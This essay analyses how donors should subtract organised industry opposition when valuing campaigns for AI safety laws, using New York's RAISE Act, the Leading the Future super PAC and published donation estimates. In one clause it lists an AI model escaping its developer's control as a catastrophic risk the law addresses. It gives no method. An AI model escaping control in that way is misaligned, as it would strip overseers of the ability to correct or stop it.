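# Counting organised opposition as a cost when estimating the value of AI safety laws

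## Policy wins, organised opposition and what an estimate should subtract

AI safety laws set rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, to reduce the risk of serious harm. Donors, charities and some AI companies pay for campaigns to pass these laws. A successful campaign can also provoke opponents into spending money to undo the law or stop the next one.

This may have happened in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and an amended final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers "frontier models", general-purpose AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers must report critical safety incidents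 to the state within 72 hours. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Such risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do over a billion dollars of damage.

Alex Bores, a state assembly member, co-sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Common Dreams, citing CNBC, reported that he was the first target of Leading the Future, which gave his sponsorship of the Act as the reason. Leading the Future is a political committee funded in part by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) puts the committee's spending on the race at more than $7.6 million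 before Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

The law may have caused some of this opposition, and an estimate of the law's value should subtract that part. Anyone who funds campaigns for such laws then has to work out how much to subtract and in what units.

### What a cost-effectiveness estimate contains

A cost-effectiveness estimate of advocacy asks how much good each dollar of campaigning does. In its simplest form it is

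value per dollar = (added chance of adoption × value of the rule) ÷ money spent.

A policy win is an adopted law, regulation or executive order that AI safety advocates sought. In an invented example, a campaign costs $2 million and raises the chance that a legislature adopts such a rule from 30% to 40%. If the rule is worth $100 million to society, the campaign has produced $10 million of expected value, or $5 per dollar spent.

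The estimate compares the world with the campaign to the counterfactual, the world without it, so it counts only how much the campaign raised the bill's chance of passing. If the legislature would have passed the bill anyway, the campaign achieved nothing, however good the bill. A law that opponents repeal after a year does less good than one that stays in force, so the value of the rule also depends on persistence, which is how much more likely a policy is to be in force years later because a government adopted it earlier.

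The backlash term in the estimate subtracts the harm opponents do in response. Suppose that in the example their response destroys $4 million of expected value. The return then falls from $5 to $3 per dollar. The break-even value of the backlash term is $8 million, because at that level of harm the campaign's estimated net value is zero.

That term should count the harm opponents cause rather than the money they spend, because spending does harm only through its effects. A committee can spend $10 million on advertisements that change no law or vote, or that even help the other side. Before the vote, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) judged that the heavy advertising in the Bores race had mostly raised the candidate's profile. After the primary, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that industry money had made AI a more visible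 issue for voters.

One such result is a reversal, the loss of a rule's effect after adoption, whether by repeal, weakening, delay, a court ruling or an override from a higher level of government. Another is the failure of a later law. New York has a possible example. In November 2026, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a proposed second version of the Act that would require independent audits and might limit the computing power available to AI companies. If legislators who watched the Bores race are now less willing to sponsor it, the opposition has done damage even though the original Act is unchanged. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry whom Michigan Public interviewed, thought that sending a message to other candidates was a major purpose of the spending on both sides, but her view is about motive and doesn't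 establish whether the message worked.

### Opposition that exists anyway and opposition that a campaign causes

Counter-mobilization means organising and spending by opponents in reaction to a policy win or an attempt at one. The backlash term should contain only the harm from this induced opposition, meaning opposition that would not have happened without the win or the attempt. Counting everything opponents spend would overstate that harm, because companies lobby against rules that would cost them money whether or not anyone has recently won such a rule, and a growing industry will probably lobby more each year in any case.

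Leading the Future is hard to classify on this test. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, told CNBC that the work was urgent because the technology was still in its "early innings" and spreading quickly (CNBC report, reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office). That reason would hold even if RAISE had never existed. Yet when the committee launched in August 2025, Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, also described it as a "counterforce" to people who wanted to slow AI down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). That sounds much more like a reaction to advocacy.

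The choice of Bores as a target does not establish how much of the committee's spending RAISE caused. The committee had announced its $100 million before it named anyone, so RAISE may have affected where some of the money went without adding to the total. In that case, attributing the whole $7.6 million to the Act would be a mistake, since another supporter of regulation would have faced the same advertisements. But if the prospect of laws like RAISE helped persuade donors to give in the first place, $7.6 million is too low, because part of what the committee spent in every other race should be counted too.

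Induced opposition can be further divided into what a win causes and what the attempt causes. A win gives opponents a law to repeal, a sponsor to punish and a precedent to stop from spreading. An attempt can rouse them even if no law results. The standard example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models, which passed both houses of the legislature but was vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom. By then OpenAI, Google, Meta, several prominent investors and AI trade groups had come out against it, and Andreessen Horowitz had run a loud public campaign, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill and is not presented as neutral.

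Harm provoked by a win should be counted differently from harm provoked by the campaign itself. Suppose that a win would provoke $20 million of harm. A campaign that raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points is responsible for a tenth of that, or $2 million. If the campaign itself provokes $2 million of harm, by alarming companies that had previously ignored the issue, the full amount counts even if the bill fails. An estimate that subtracts backlash only after a victory will therefore overvalue campaigns that are unlikely to succeed.

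RAISE falls between the two. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and Hochul signed it in December. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* shows that the committee picked its target while the bill was still waiting for her decision. The attack on Bores was therefore a response to an attempt that had come close to succeeding, not to the signing, and the committee would have had much the same motive if Hochul had vetoed the bill.

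An attempt to pass a law can also have delayed benefits. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents SB 53, the narrower transparency bill that followed, as enacting the group's recommendations. Wiener wrote both bills, so he has an interest in presenting SB 53 this way. Still, an estimate that subtracts for the opposition SB 1047 provoked should also add any benefit it had for SB 53.

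### How opponents can act in the United States

Most of the evidence on these questions is American, and it depends on what American law makes public. Lobbying, the direct persuasion of legislators and officials, is the most routine channel. Federal lobbyists must register and file quarterly reports, which the public can search on the site for *Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Reports*. Small operations are exempt. Guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives sets the threshold for an organisation with its own lobbyists at $16,000 of expenses in a quarter. Lobbying of state legislatures, where most AI safety bills have so far begun, falls under separate state rules.

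Organised opposition can also work through elections. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, may take no more than $5,000 a year from an individual and may give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election. A super PAC, the legal form that Leading the Future uses, may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces the form to two 2010 decisions in which the courts reasoned that spending carries no risk of corruption if the candidate is not involved in it. Under the rules in the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, super PACs can take money from individuals, companies, labour unions and other committees, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors. They must file public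 reports with the commission, so researchers can study this form of opposition fairly well.

Nonprofits' finances are much harder to trace. A "social welfare" organisation, known as a 501(c)(4) after its section of the US tax code, can do some political work and generally does not have to name its donors, as Ballotpedia explains. Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* cites Crossroads GPS, which reported spending more than $6 million on an Ohio election but named no donors. Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which opened a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national approach to AI. Supporters of regulation also use nonprofits. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which is on the opposite side from Leading the Future, but did not have to disclose it. A tally of opposition based on public filings is therefore likely to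 be too low, by an amount that nobody outside the organisations can work out.

Opponents who lose in a state can also turn to Congress. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state laws, either expressly or by implication where the two conflict. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sets out this doctrine, known as preemption. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposes both preemption and a moratorium, distinguishes the two on the grounds that a moratorium pauses states' authority temporarily and need not replace it with a federal standard.

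By September 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier models, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The Senate defeated an attempt to override state AI laws in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but others followed. President Trump signed an order that December threatening to sue states over their AI laws. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

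Preemption complicates the backlash term because it can also affect laws other than the one that provoked it. One act of Congress could override the frontier laws of all three states. If a win in New York makes such an act slightly more likely, part of the expected loss falls on California and Illinois, and an estimate based only on whether RAISE is still in force will leave that part out.

### What the opponents object to

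The opponents have a case, and parts of it have persuaded people outside the industry. Rules cost money to follow, and vague rules cost more because companies have to guess what will satisfy the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul herself, in a memorandum issued when she signed RAISE, complained that the legislature's text placed broad duties on developers of large models without being specific enough about them. The final version addresses some of these concerns by following California's law closely and reserving its heaviest duties for companies with very large revenues.

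Opponents complain most often about differing state rules. An early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The worry has some basis, since 38 states adopted AI laws of some kind in 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). It is weaker for frontier laws. A developer has 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York, which is a nuisance, but a company can manage it by meeting the shorter deadline everywhere. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework instead, while Bores says the opponents want no regulation at all. If the committee supported a federal bill with comparable duties, that would be strong evidence for its description over his.

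In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, a spokesman for the committee said that consistent national rules would help the United States "win the race against China". The argument is that a rule that slows American developers but not Chinese ones gives the lead to companies the rule doesn't cover, perhaps with no gain in safety. The strength of this argument depends on how much a given rule slows developers. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents should not slow a large developer much, but limits on computing power, like those considered in the second RAISE proposal, could. Not all advocates of light regulation object to the existing laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

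These objections affect the estimate because a reversal is a loss only if the rule was good. If a law does more harm than good, opponents who get it repealed benefit the public. A donor who is unsure whether a law is good should account for that doubt in both the value of passing it and the loss from repeal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule has a 75% chance of being worth $100 million and a 25% chance of doing $100 million of damage. Its expected value is $50 million, and so is the expected loss from an immediate repeal. A supporter who was confident in the rule would put both at $100 million.

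Estimates should treat the weakening of a bill with the same care. Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* reported that the version of RAISE the legislature passed had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final law has a maximum of $1 million. A supporter might well count the smaller fines as a loss and the clearer drafting as an improvement, although both came out of the same negotiation.

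## A formula for value net of backlash

Opposition can damage the rule that a campaign wins, and it can damage the prospects of later rules. Some of the damage to later rules follows only from a win, and some follows from the attempt even if it fails. One formula covers all of these losses:

N = Δp × [V × (s − b) − w × W] − a × W

N is the campaign's estimated value after subtracting backlash but before subtracting what the campaign cost. The sections below explain the other symbols using an invented example.

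### The value of the rule itself

Grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, already use a simpler version of this calculation. Coefficient Giving's *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) multiplies the yearly benefits a grant would bring by the number of years they last and the chance of success, then divides by the cost. In the formula above, V stands for the total benefits and Δp replaces the chance of success.

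Δp is how much the campaign raises the law's chance of adoption. In the example it is 0.05, perhaps a rise from 40% to 45%. Estimates for real campaigns vary widely. Tan's *Deep Report on Hypertension* gives advocacy for salt-reduction policies a 9% chance of success, based on the record of earlier campaigns and judgement about the particular case. A spreadsheet on a proposed campaign for higher tobacco taxes in Mongolia, *CEA 13% point tax increase*, gives a figure of 27%.

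V is the rule's value if it stays fully in force. The example sets V at 100 and measures everything else on that scale. V should include only the years of benefit that the campaign adds, because a legislature that rejects a rule this year may pass a similar one later. Hickman assumes by default that a grant brings a benefit forward by five years, but the right number of years depends heavily on the policy. Tan puts the chance that a country would adopt the salt policies without a campaign at 1% a year, while the Mongolian spreadsheet uses 22% a year for the tobacco tax. At 22%, the government would more likely than not have raised the tax within three years anyway, so most of the value of a successful campaign comes early.

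The next symbol, s, is the share of V that survives the opposition that would exist anyway. Suppose ordinary opponents have a 40% chance of reversing the rule halfway through its useful life. Half the value has arrived by then, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of V, and s is 0.8. Without any backlash, the campaign is worth 0.05 × 100 × 0.8 = 4.0.

The term b is the further share of the rule's value lost to induced opposition. Suppose the win provokes opponents into organising, and this raises the chance of reversal by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. A reversal still destroys half the value, so b is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the estimate falls to 0.05 × 100 × (0.8 − 0.10) = 3.5. A later section covers what evidence there is for a figure like 20 points.

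The share of the rule's value lost on reversal, here half, matters as much as the 20-point rise in the chance of reversal. If opponents repeal the rule only after it has done 80% of its good, the same 20-point rise makes b 0.04. The loss is also smaller if they weaken the rule but leave most of it in force.

Backlash that makes reversal more likely also does more harm when the law was unlikely to pass soon anyway. The Mongolian spreadsheet includes a 1% chance each year that the government reverses the tax increase. It adds this to the 22% chance that the government would have raised the tax without the campaign and to two smaller adjustments, reducing the value of future benefits by 27.2% a year. It has no separate term for opposition that the tax itself might provoke. Suppose opposition from tobacco companies raised the chance of reversal to 3% a year. If the yearly benefit were constant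 and the calculation ran indefinitely, the total would fall by only about 7%. If the government would never have raised the tax without the campaign, the total would fall by about 28%.

### The effect on later rules

W is the value of the later rules at stake. In the example, W is 300, which could represent three similar laws in other states or one federal law worth three times as much as the first rule. W also includes laws already in force elsewhere if a win could help persuade Congress to override them.

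A win lowers the chances of these rules by w. In the example w is 0.05, so a later law that had a 50% chance of passing now has 45%. The expected loss is 0.05 × 300 = 15. This term is inside the brackets because the loss happens only if the first rule passes. The rule itself is worth 70 after opposition. Subtracting 15 leaves 55, and the campaign's share is 0.05 × 55 = 2.75.

w can also represent delay. If a win delays every later rule by a year, and each would otherwise have done good for twenty years, the loss is a twentieth of W, so w is again 0.05.

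Finally, a is how much the attempt lowers the chances of later rules, whether or not it succeeds. In the example it is only 0.005, or half a percentage point. The loss is 0.005 × 300 = 1.5, and the final estimate is 1.25.

| What the estimate includes | Calculation | N |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opposition only | 0.05 × 100 × 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Induced damage to the rule itself (b) | 0.05 × 100 × (0.8 − 0.10) | 3.5 |
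| Damage to later rules from a win (w) | 0.05 × (70 − 15) | 2.75 |
| Damage to later rules from the attempt (a) | 2.75 − 1.5 | 1.25 |

With these figures, if the rule were worth $1 billion, backlash would reduce the campaign's expected benefit from $40 million to $12.5 million. If the campaign cost $5 million, its return would fall from $8 to $2.50 per dollar.

Both w and a can be negative, and subtracting a negative value raises the estimate. According to an essay on evaluating advocacy in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, early successes may mobilise the opposition and make later change harder, but they can also set a precedent and create political momentum. The essay gives the example of welfare reforms that American states adopted in the 1980s and early 1990s, which encouraged national policymakers to try something more ambitious. A failed attempt can also help. The campaign for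 the Equal Rights Amendment did not change the US Constitution, but it led to court decisions that achieved much of what its supporters wanted. A later section covers the evidence on whether AI laws help or hinder the laws that follow them.

### Why the cost of attempting weighs so heavily

In the example, a is a tenth of w, yet it lowers the estimate by 1.5 while w lowers it by only 0.75. This is because opponents react to the attempt whether or not it changes the outcome, but the campaign changes the outcome only one time in twenty, so it is responsible for only a twentieth of the harm that a win provokes.

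The difference is easier to see for a donor who funds twenty campaigns like this one. The donor should expect one extra win from them. That win is worth 70 after accounting for opposition to the rule itself, minus 15 for the damage to later rules, which leaves 55. The twenty campaigns cost 30, so the net value is 25, or 1.25 per campaign.

The two costs are equal when a = Δp × w. If a campaign adds five percentage points to the chance of adoption, an attempt that lowers the prospects of later rules by a quarter of a point does as much expected damage as a win that lowers them by five points. If the campaign in the example raised the chance of adoption by 50 points, the cost of winning would be 7.5 and the cost of attempting would still be 1.5. Backlash against attempts is therefore mainly a problem for campaigns that add little to the chance of adoption.

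That is awkward for funders who like long shots. Hickman describes Coefficient Giving's approach as "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Hickman's example of a project that delivers no value is a housing reform that fails to pass. Treating a failed campaign as worth zero means setting *a* to zero. This is harmless if nobody noticed the campaign, but it's a mistake if the campaign led an industry to start a political committee.

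Leading the Future's leaders attacked Bores while RAISE was still a bill, accusing him of pushing legislation that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Any harm the attack did to later laws therefore belongs in *a*. But a donor who joined the campaign for RAISE near the end did not cause that harm, because Bores would have sponsored the bill without the donor's money. Someone who had persuaded him to take up the issue would be responsible for much more of it.

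The same question arises about the committee's existence. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, doubted that the industry would have spent the money if Anthropic had not been trying to advance state laws (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). If he is right, much of the harm from that spending is a cost of attempting to pass a law, since the committee launched before Hochul signed RAISE.

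### Four errors

The loss in the formula should be the effects of opponents' spending. The easiest mistake is to enter the dollar amount instead. Rogelberg puts Leading the Future's spending against Bores at $8 million. That money could have done harm by changing who won the seat or by discouraging other politicians from sponsoring similar bills.

The spending probably did little harm through its effect on who won the seat. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also co-sponsored RAISE, as Axios noted, and he promised to pursue the same agenda on AI. He was the favourite anyway and had a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. The effect on other politicians is much harder to judge, but if the spending discouraged them, the harm could easily exceed $8 million. A modest amount of lobbying that secured a preemption clause in a federal bill could do even more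 damage.

Another error is to count the same dilution in both s and b. Dilution means weakening a rule, for instance through exemptions, lower fines or poor enforcement. An analyst might find that similar laws in the past lost 20% of their value to reversal and dilution. Some of those laws will have provoked opponents too, so the 20% already includes some losses from induced opposition. If half of the loss was induced, s should be 0.9 and b should be 0.1, which leaves 0.8. An analyst who sets s at 0.8 and then subtracts another 0.1 for backlash has counted the induced half twice. In the example, this error reduces N from 1.75 to 1.25.

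V can overlap with s in the same way. If V is the value of the bill as its sponsors first wrote it, s has to allow for what they gave up in negotiation. If V is the value of the final text, it already reflects those concessions, and s should cover only what happens after adoption.

Double counting can also make a campaign look too good. If s is 0.8 only because supporters will later pay lobbyists and lawyers to defend the law, some of the credit for the surviving value belongs to that defence rather than the original campaign. Coefficient Giving has a similar problem with farm animal campaigns, which first win a promise from a company and then have to make the company keep it. Its *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) describes adjusting the credit for winning a promise, usually by 40–60%, and making a similar adjustment to the credit for getting the company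 to carry it out. An estimate for an AI law could similarly divide the credit between passing the law and defending it.

Ignoring the supporters' response makes backlash look worse than it is. Groups that favour AI regulation, including Public First Action, spent $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. By the end of June 2026, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million in all. Its organisers attributed the surge in donations to anger at the industry's attacks on candidates who support regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The organisers have an obvious interest in that explanation, but it's plausible.

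An analyst should test supporters' money in the same way as opponents' money, by asking whether the win or the attempt caused it and what it changed. Some of the support for Bores was not a reaction to the attack on him. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* mentions an October 2025 post that had already recommended donations to him as unusually cost-effective. Leading the Future named him as a target a month later. Support of this kind still reduces *a* if his work on RAISE attracted it. The reduction is smaller if the donors would otherwise have funded another AI safety campaign, because that campaign loses the money.

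The remaining error is to assume that V is positive. In the earlier example, a one-in-four chance that a rule was harmful halved its expected value. If V is halved to 50 here and nothing else changes, N falls to −0.5. The campaign would then do more harm than good on average, because it would endanger later rules the donor is sure about for the sake of a rule the donor doubts. If the same doubt applies to the later rules, W falls to 150 and N is about 0.6. A donor who halves V should therefore consider whether to lower W too.

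Others besides opponents of regulation share this doubt. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a model that compares charitable projects in different fields. By default, the model includes a nontrivial chance that a project meant to reduce the risk from AI increases it.

### What the formula leaves out

Some people who study advocacy would object to any formula. The essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to evaluate a single project with much confidence, and recommends that funders rely on trained judgement and assess whole portfolios over long periods. This is a good objection to treating 1.25 as a measurement, but a weaker one to using the formula to organise guesses. A donor who declines to estimate w and a still has to decide whether to fund the campaign, and leaving w and a out of that decision has the same result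 as setting them to zero.

The formula also leaves out timing, because V and W are single totals. Delaying a later rule by two years does little harm if the danger it addresses is far off, but may forfeit nearly all of the rule's value if the danger arrives within those two years. Opposition also changes over time. A committee that raises money for one election may fade afterwards or become permanent, and the formula has one value of w for both cases.

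The formula also treats its terms as independent, so that an analyst can estimate each one separately and multiply the averages. Rethink Priorities lists the same simplification among the limitations of its own model and warns that correlations it left out could be decisive. A law's quality and its survival are probably correlated. If bad laws are easier to repeal, the rule with a 75% chance of being worth 100 and a 25% chance of being worth −100 might keep 70% of its effect if it is good but only 30% if it is bad. Its expected value would then be 0.75 × 70 − 0.25 × 30 = 45. Multiplying the average value, 50, by the average share that survives, 0.6, gives 30.

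A campaign's size may also affect several terms at once. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich employees of AI companies to look for ways to influence policy, and warns that pouring their money into the few existing advocacy groups could invite "forceful backlash". Suppose that a much larger campaign raised Δp in the example from 0.05 to 0.08, but alarmed the industry enough to raise a from 0.005 to 0.015. The larger campaign would be more likely to win its law, but its estimated value would fall from 1.25 to −0.1.

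## Whether existing estimates of AI advocacy count backlash

No published estimate of the value of AI advocacy appears to account fully for backlash. The closest is a 10% discount in a calculation about Alex Bores's campaign for Congress, and it covers little more than what a super PAC might spend in response to his fundraising. Other estimates leave opposition out or assume it would be about the same whatever advocates did.

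### Donations to Alex Bores

In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Eric Neyman (2025), who has written about political donations for several years, estimated what a donation to Bores would achieve on the day Bores announced his candidacy. He estimated how much the money would raise Bores's chance of winning, and then how much a win would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe.

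The district is safely Democratic, so only the primary matters, and extra votes help only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly. A simple version of the model treats every winning margin from 0 to 30 percentage points as equally likely, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin below one point. Bores, one of three main candidates, has a two-thirds chance of finishing in the top two and, if he does, a one-half chance of losing. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 90 chance that he loses by less than a point. A more detailed model of the vote shares gave a somewhat higher figure, and Neyman settled on a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes out of about 90,000.

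Neyman guessed that the campaign could gain one vote for every $300 it spent. An extra $300,000 would bring in 1,000 votes and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 points, at a cost of about $190,000 per point. Early money is worth more, because a candidate who raises a lot at the start attracts endorsements. He therefore multiplied the value of launch-day donations by 2.5 and of other 2025 donations by 2, which cut the cost per point to about $75,000 and $95,000 respectively. The discount for opposition raised these figures to $85,000 and $105,000.

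The value of a win is much more speculative. Neyman estimated that existential risk would be five percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions rather than generally unwise ones. He attributed a tenth of that difference to Congress and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. Doubling the result to account for what Bores might do in other posts, such as a cabinet job, gives a risk reduction of 1 in 5,000. At the launch-day price, lowering existential risk by 1 in 10,000 would cost about $4.25 million. Neyman later rated donations to Bores as about 25 times better than donations to standard AI safety charities.

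To set the opposition discount, Neyman imagined that Bores raised an extra $1 million. He thought there was an 80% chance that the technology industry's super PAC would oppose Bores even if he raised very little, and that it would then spend about $300,000 more in reply to the extra million. There was a further 5% chance that the fundraising would draw the committee into a race it would otherwise have ignored, where it would spend about $2 million. He counted a super PAC's dollar as worth a quarter of an early donation, because super PACs can't coordinate with candidates and their spending does less to attract endorsements. The expected loss is

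(0.80 × $300,000 + 0.05 × $2 million) ÷ 4 = $85,000,

or 8.5% of the extra million. Neyman rounded this up to 10%, mainly because a defeat for Bores might make other politicians afraid of the committee.

The discount depends on how much of Leading the Future's spending against Bores was a reply to his fundraising, so the roughly $8 million it went on to spend doesn't in itself make the discount wrong. Replacing $2 million with $8 million in the calculation raises the discount from 8.5% to 16% and the launch-day cost to about $89,000 per point. If the committee had also matched every extra dollar Bores raised, the discount would be 30% and the cost about $107,000 per point. Spending in reply would have to be far larger to overturn the estimate, at least if a super PAC's dollar is worth as little as Neyman assumed.

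The effect on other politicians could be much more important. In April 2026, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* described Leading the Future as trying to make an example of Bores rather than reduce his chances. Neyman had heard that advisers were warning members of Congress not to support AI safety, for fear of similar attacks. He saw this as another reason to donate, because a Bores win would make Leading the Future look weak.

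This is sound if the donation makes a win more likely and changes nothing else. But donations can also make a race more prominent, which makes a defeat a more visible warning to other candidates. Neyman gave Bores a 30% chance of winning at that point, so defeat was more likely, and Bores did lose. Apart from rounding 8.5% to 10%, neither version of the estimate subtracts anything for the effect a defeat could have on other candidates.

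In the update, opponents' spending also affected the estimate in ways the discount missed. Neyman now expected a $3,500 donation to bring in about five votes, or $700 per vote, partly because outside groups were spending much more than he had expected and each further dollar achieved less. He cut the value of donations by a factor of about 2.5, both for this reason and because he now thought campaign spending was less effective in general. But he also thought the attacks had raised Bores's chances by bringing him favourable coverage, so the opposition's direct effect on the race could have been positive or negative.

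### Dickens's check of the model

Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the first half of the model, from donations to the chance of winning, and used ranges instead of single figures for most inputs. Dickens accepted the structure and most of the numbers but found much more uncertainty. For donations made later in 2025, the middle 50% of Dickens's estimates run from $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point, while Neyman's figures imply a range of about $49,000 to $210,000.

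The result depends most on the cost of a vote, for which the evidence is limited. Dickens found a study by Bombardini and Trebbi that estimated it at $145 in congressional elections between 1990 and 2000, and a randomised experiment with campaign mail that implied an implausibly low cost. Neyman's estimate of $300 per vote in an expensive New York primary seemed reasonable by comparison, but Dickens gave it a range in which the 75th percentile was ten times the 25th.

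Dickens thought the 10% opposition discount was too low but had no evidence for a better number, so the new model uses a range centred on 10%. Dickens called the discount and the multiplier for early money "completely made up", and ranked them just behind the cost of a vote in importance. Super PACs can advertise directly for or against particular candidates, and Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million on attack advertisements against Bores by April 2026. Dickens mistakenly thought they couldn't, and gave this as a reason why super PAC money is less effective than ordinary donations. Correcting this mistake is a reason to make the discount larger.

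Dickens's model stops at the election. Dickens noted that a complete model would also have to estimate how members of Congress affect AI legislation and how that legislation affects the risk of extinction. Most of any adjustment for backlash would belong in those steps, where a frightened legislator or a lost bill would reduce the value of a campaign.

### ControlAI's 10% chance of a ban

ControlAI campaigns for an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that the group has about a 10% chance of achieving this with $50 million a year and about a 30% chance with $500 million. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress, $16 million of advertising, and advocates in the other G7 countries.

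The probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling", in the authors' words, after they had considered six barriers:

- ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while growing very fast.
- Its cautious estimates, such as how many people its advertising reaches, have to hold.
- It has to keep raising money at this scale.
- The issue has to become one of the ten most prominent in the United States and in two or three other major countries.
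- Governments have to act on a correct understanding of the danger.
- The major powers have to join the ban, or the countries that do join have to be strong enough to deter the rest.

An overall chance of 10% requires an average chance of about 68% at each barrier, and 30% requires about 82%. One author later told readers that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar numbers. This author had first given each barrier its own probability, but worried that adding more barriers would always lower the total, and so used intuition instead. Their agreement is weak evidence, since both work on the same campaign and share most of its assumptions.

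Organised opposition is not one of the six barriers, although it could contribute to the fifth by confusing the public debate. Miotti and colleagues expect little opposition. They argue that recent American campaigns over abortion and marijuana cost hundreds of millions of dollars because two sides were fighting each other, whereas almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence. But this argument applies only to people who accept that superintelligence would probably kill them. Investors who doubt this have a strong reason to fight a ban, because it could cost them a fortune.

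When ControlAI published the plan on a discussion forum, one reader complained that it gave no grounds for choosing 30% over 3% or 0.3%. Another asked whether the estimate allowed for AI companies lobbying harder if ControlAI had more money. Two of the authors answered that they expected little difference. They said the companies would lobby more anyway as they got closer to superintelligence, and already spent too much on lobbying to increase it a hundredfold, as ControlAI could with its own budget.

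In the formula, this amounts to claiming that nearly all the opposition is already in s, so b and a are close to zero. That may be right about the trend, but industry spending could do damage without increasing a hundredfold. If companies spending $100 million a year doubled that in response to the campaign, the increase would be twice ControlAI's $50 million budget.

Readers also argued that advocacy can backfire without organised opponents. One said that early warnings about AI had helped persuade Elon Musk to start OpenAI, and that politicians who learned how powerful AI could become might decide to race for it. One of the authors replied that without a global ban everyone would die, so the case for seeking one didn't depend on adding up good and bad outcomes. On that view, laws short of a ban have almost no value, so a failed campaign for them does little harm, though it could still hurt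 a later attempt at the ban itself.

### Green-Lowe's case for advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed for lack of funding. He argued that funders should move resources from research to advocacy, because by his count US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He valued a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths at $1 trillion, counting each life at $1 million. The rules his group wanted would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million.

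Benefits on that scale make almost any campaign look worthwhile if it can't backfire. But if the first safety law is worth $1 trillion, later ones may be worth as much, and a campaign that makes them less likely does damage on the same scale. A very large V therefore doesn't show that a campaign is worthwhile unless W is small.

Green-Lowe did consider backlash. Replying to Anton Leicht, who had warned that badly timed campaigns can strengthen opponents, he argued that opposition would appear whenever advocates introduced a serious bill. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, and most would have had jobs without any AI safety campaign. This is a good argument about lobbying against a particular bill, but it's weaker for an organisation that outlasts the bill. If one bill leads companies to found a super PAC, the next bill faces an opponent that already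 has staff and donors.

A reader objected that advocates had already caused a backlash by working through the Biden administration, which led Republicans to oppose policies they had previously been neutral about. Green-Lowe agreed that pushing for an executive order with one party's support had been careless, but insisted that bipartisan advocacy was harmless. His remedy was to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. That should make it harder for either party to treat AI safety as the other party's cause, but it does less to reduce opposition from companies, because a bill costs them the same whoever sponsors it.

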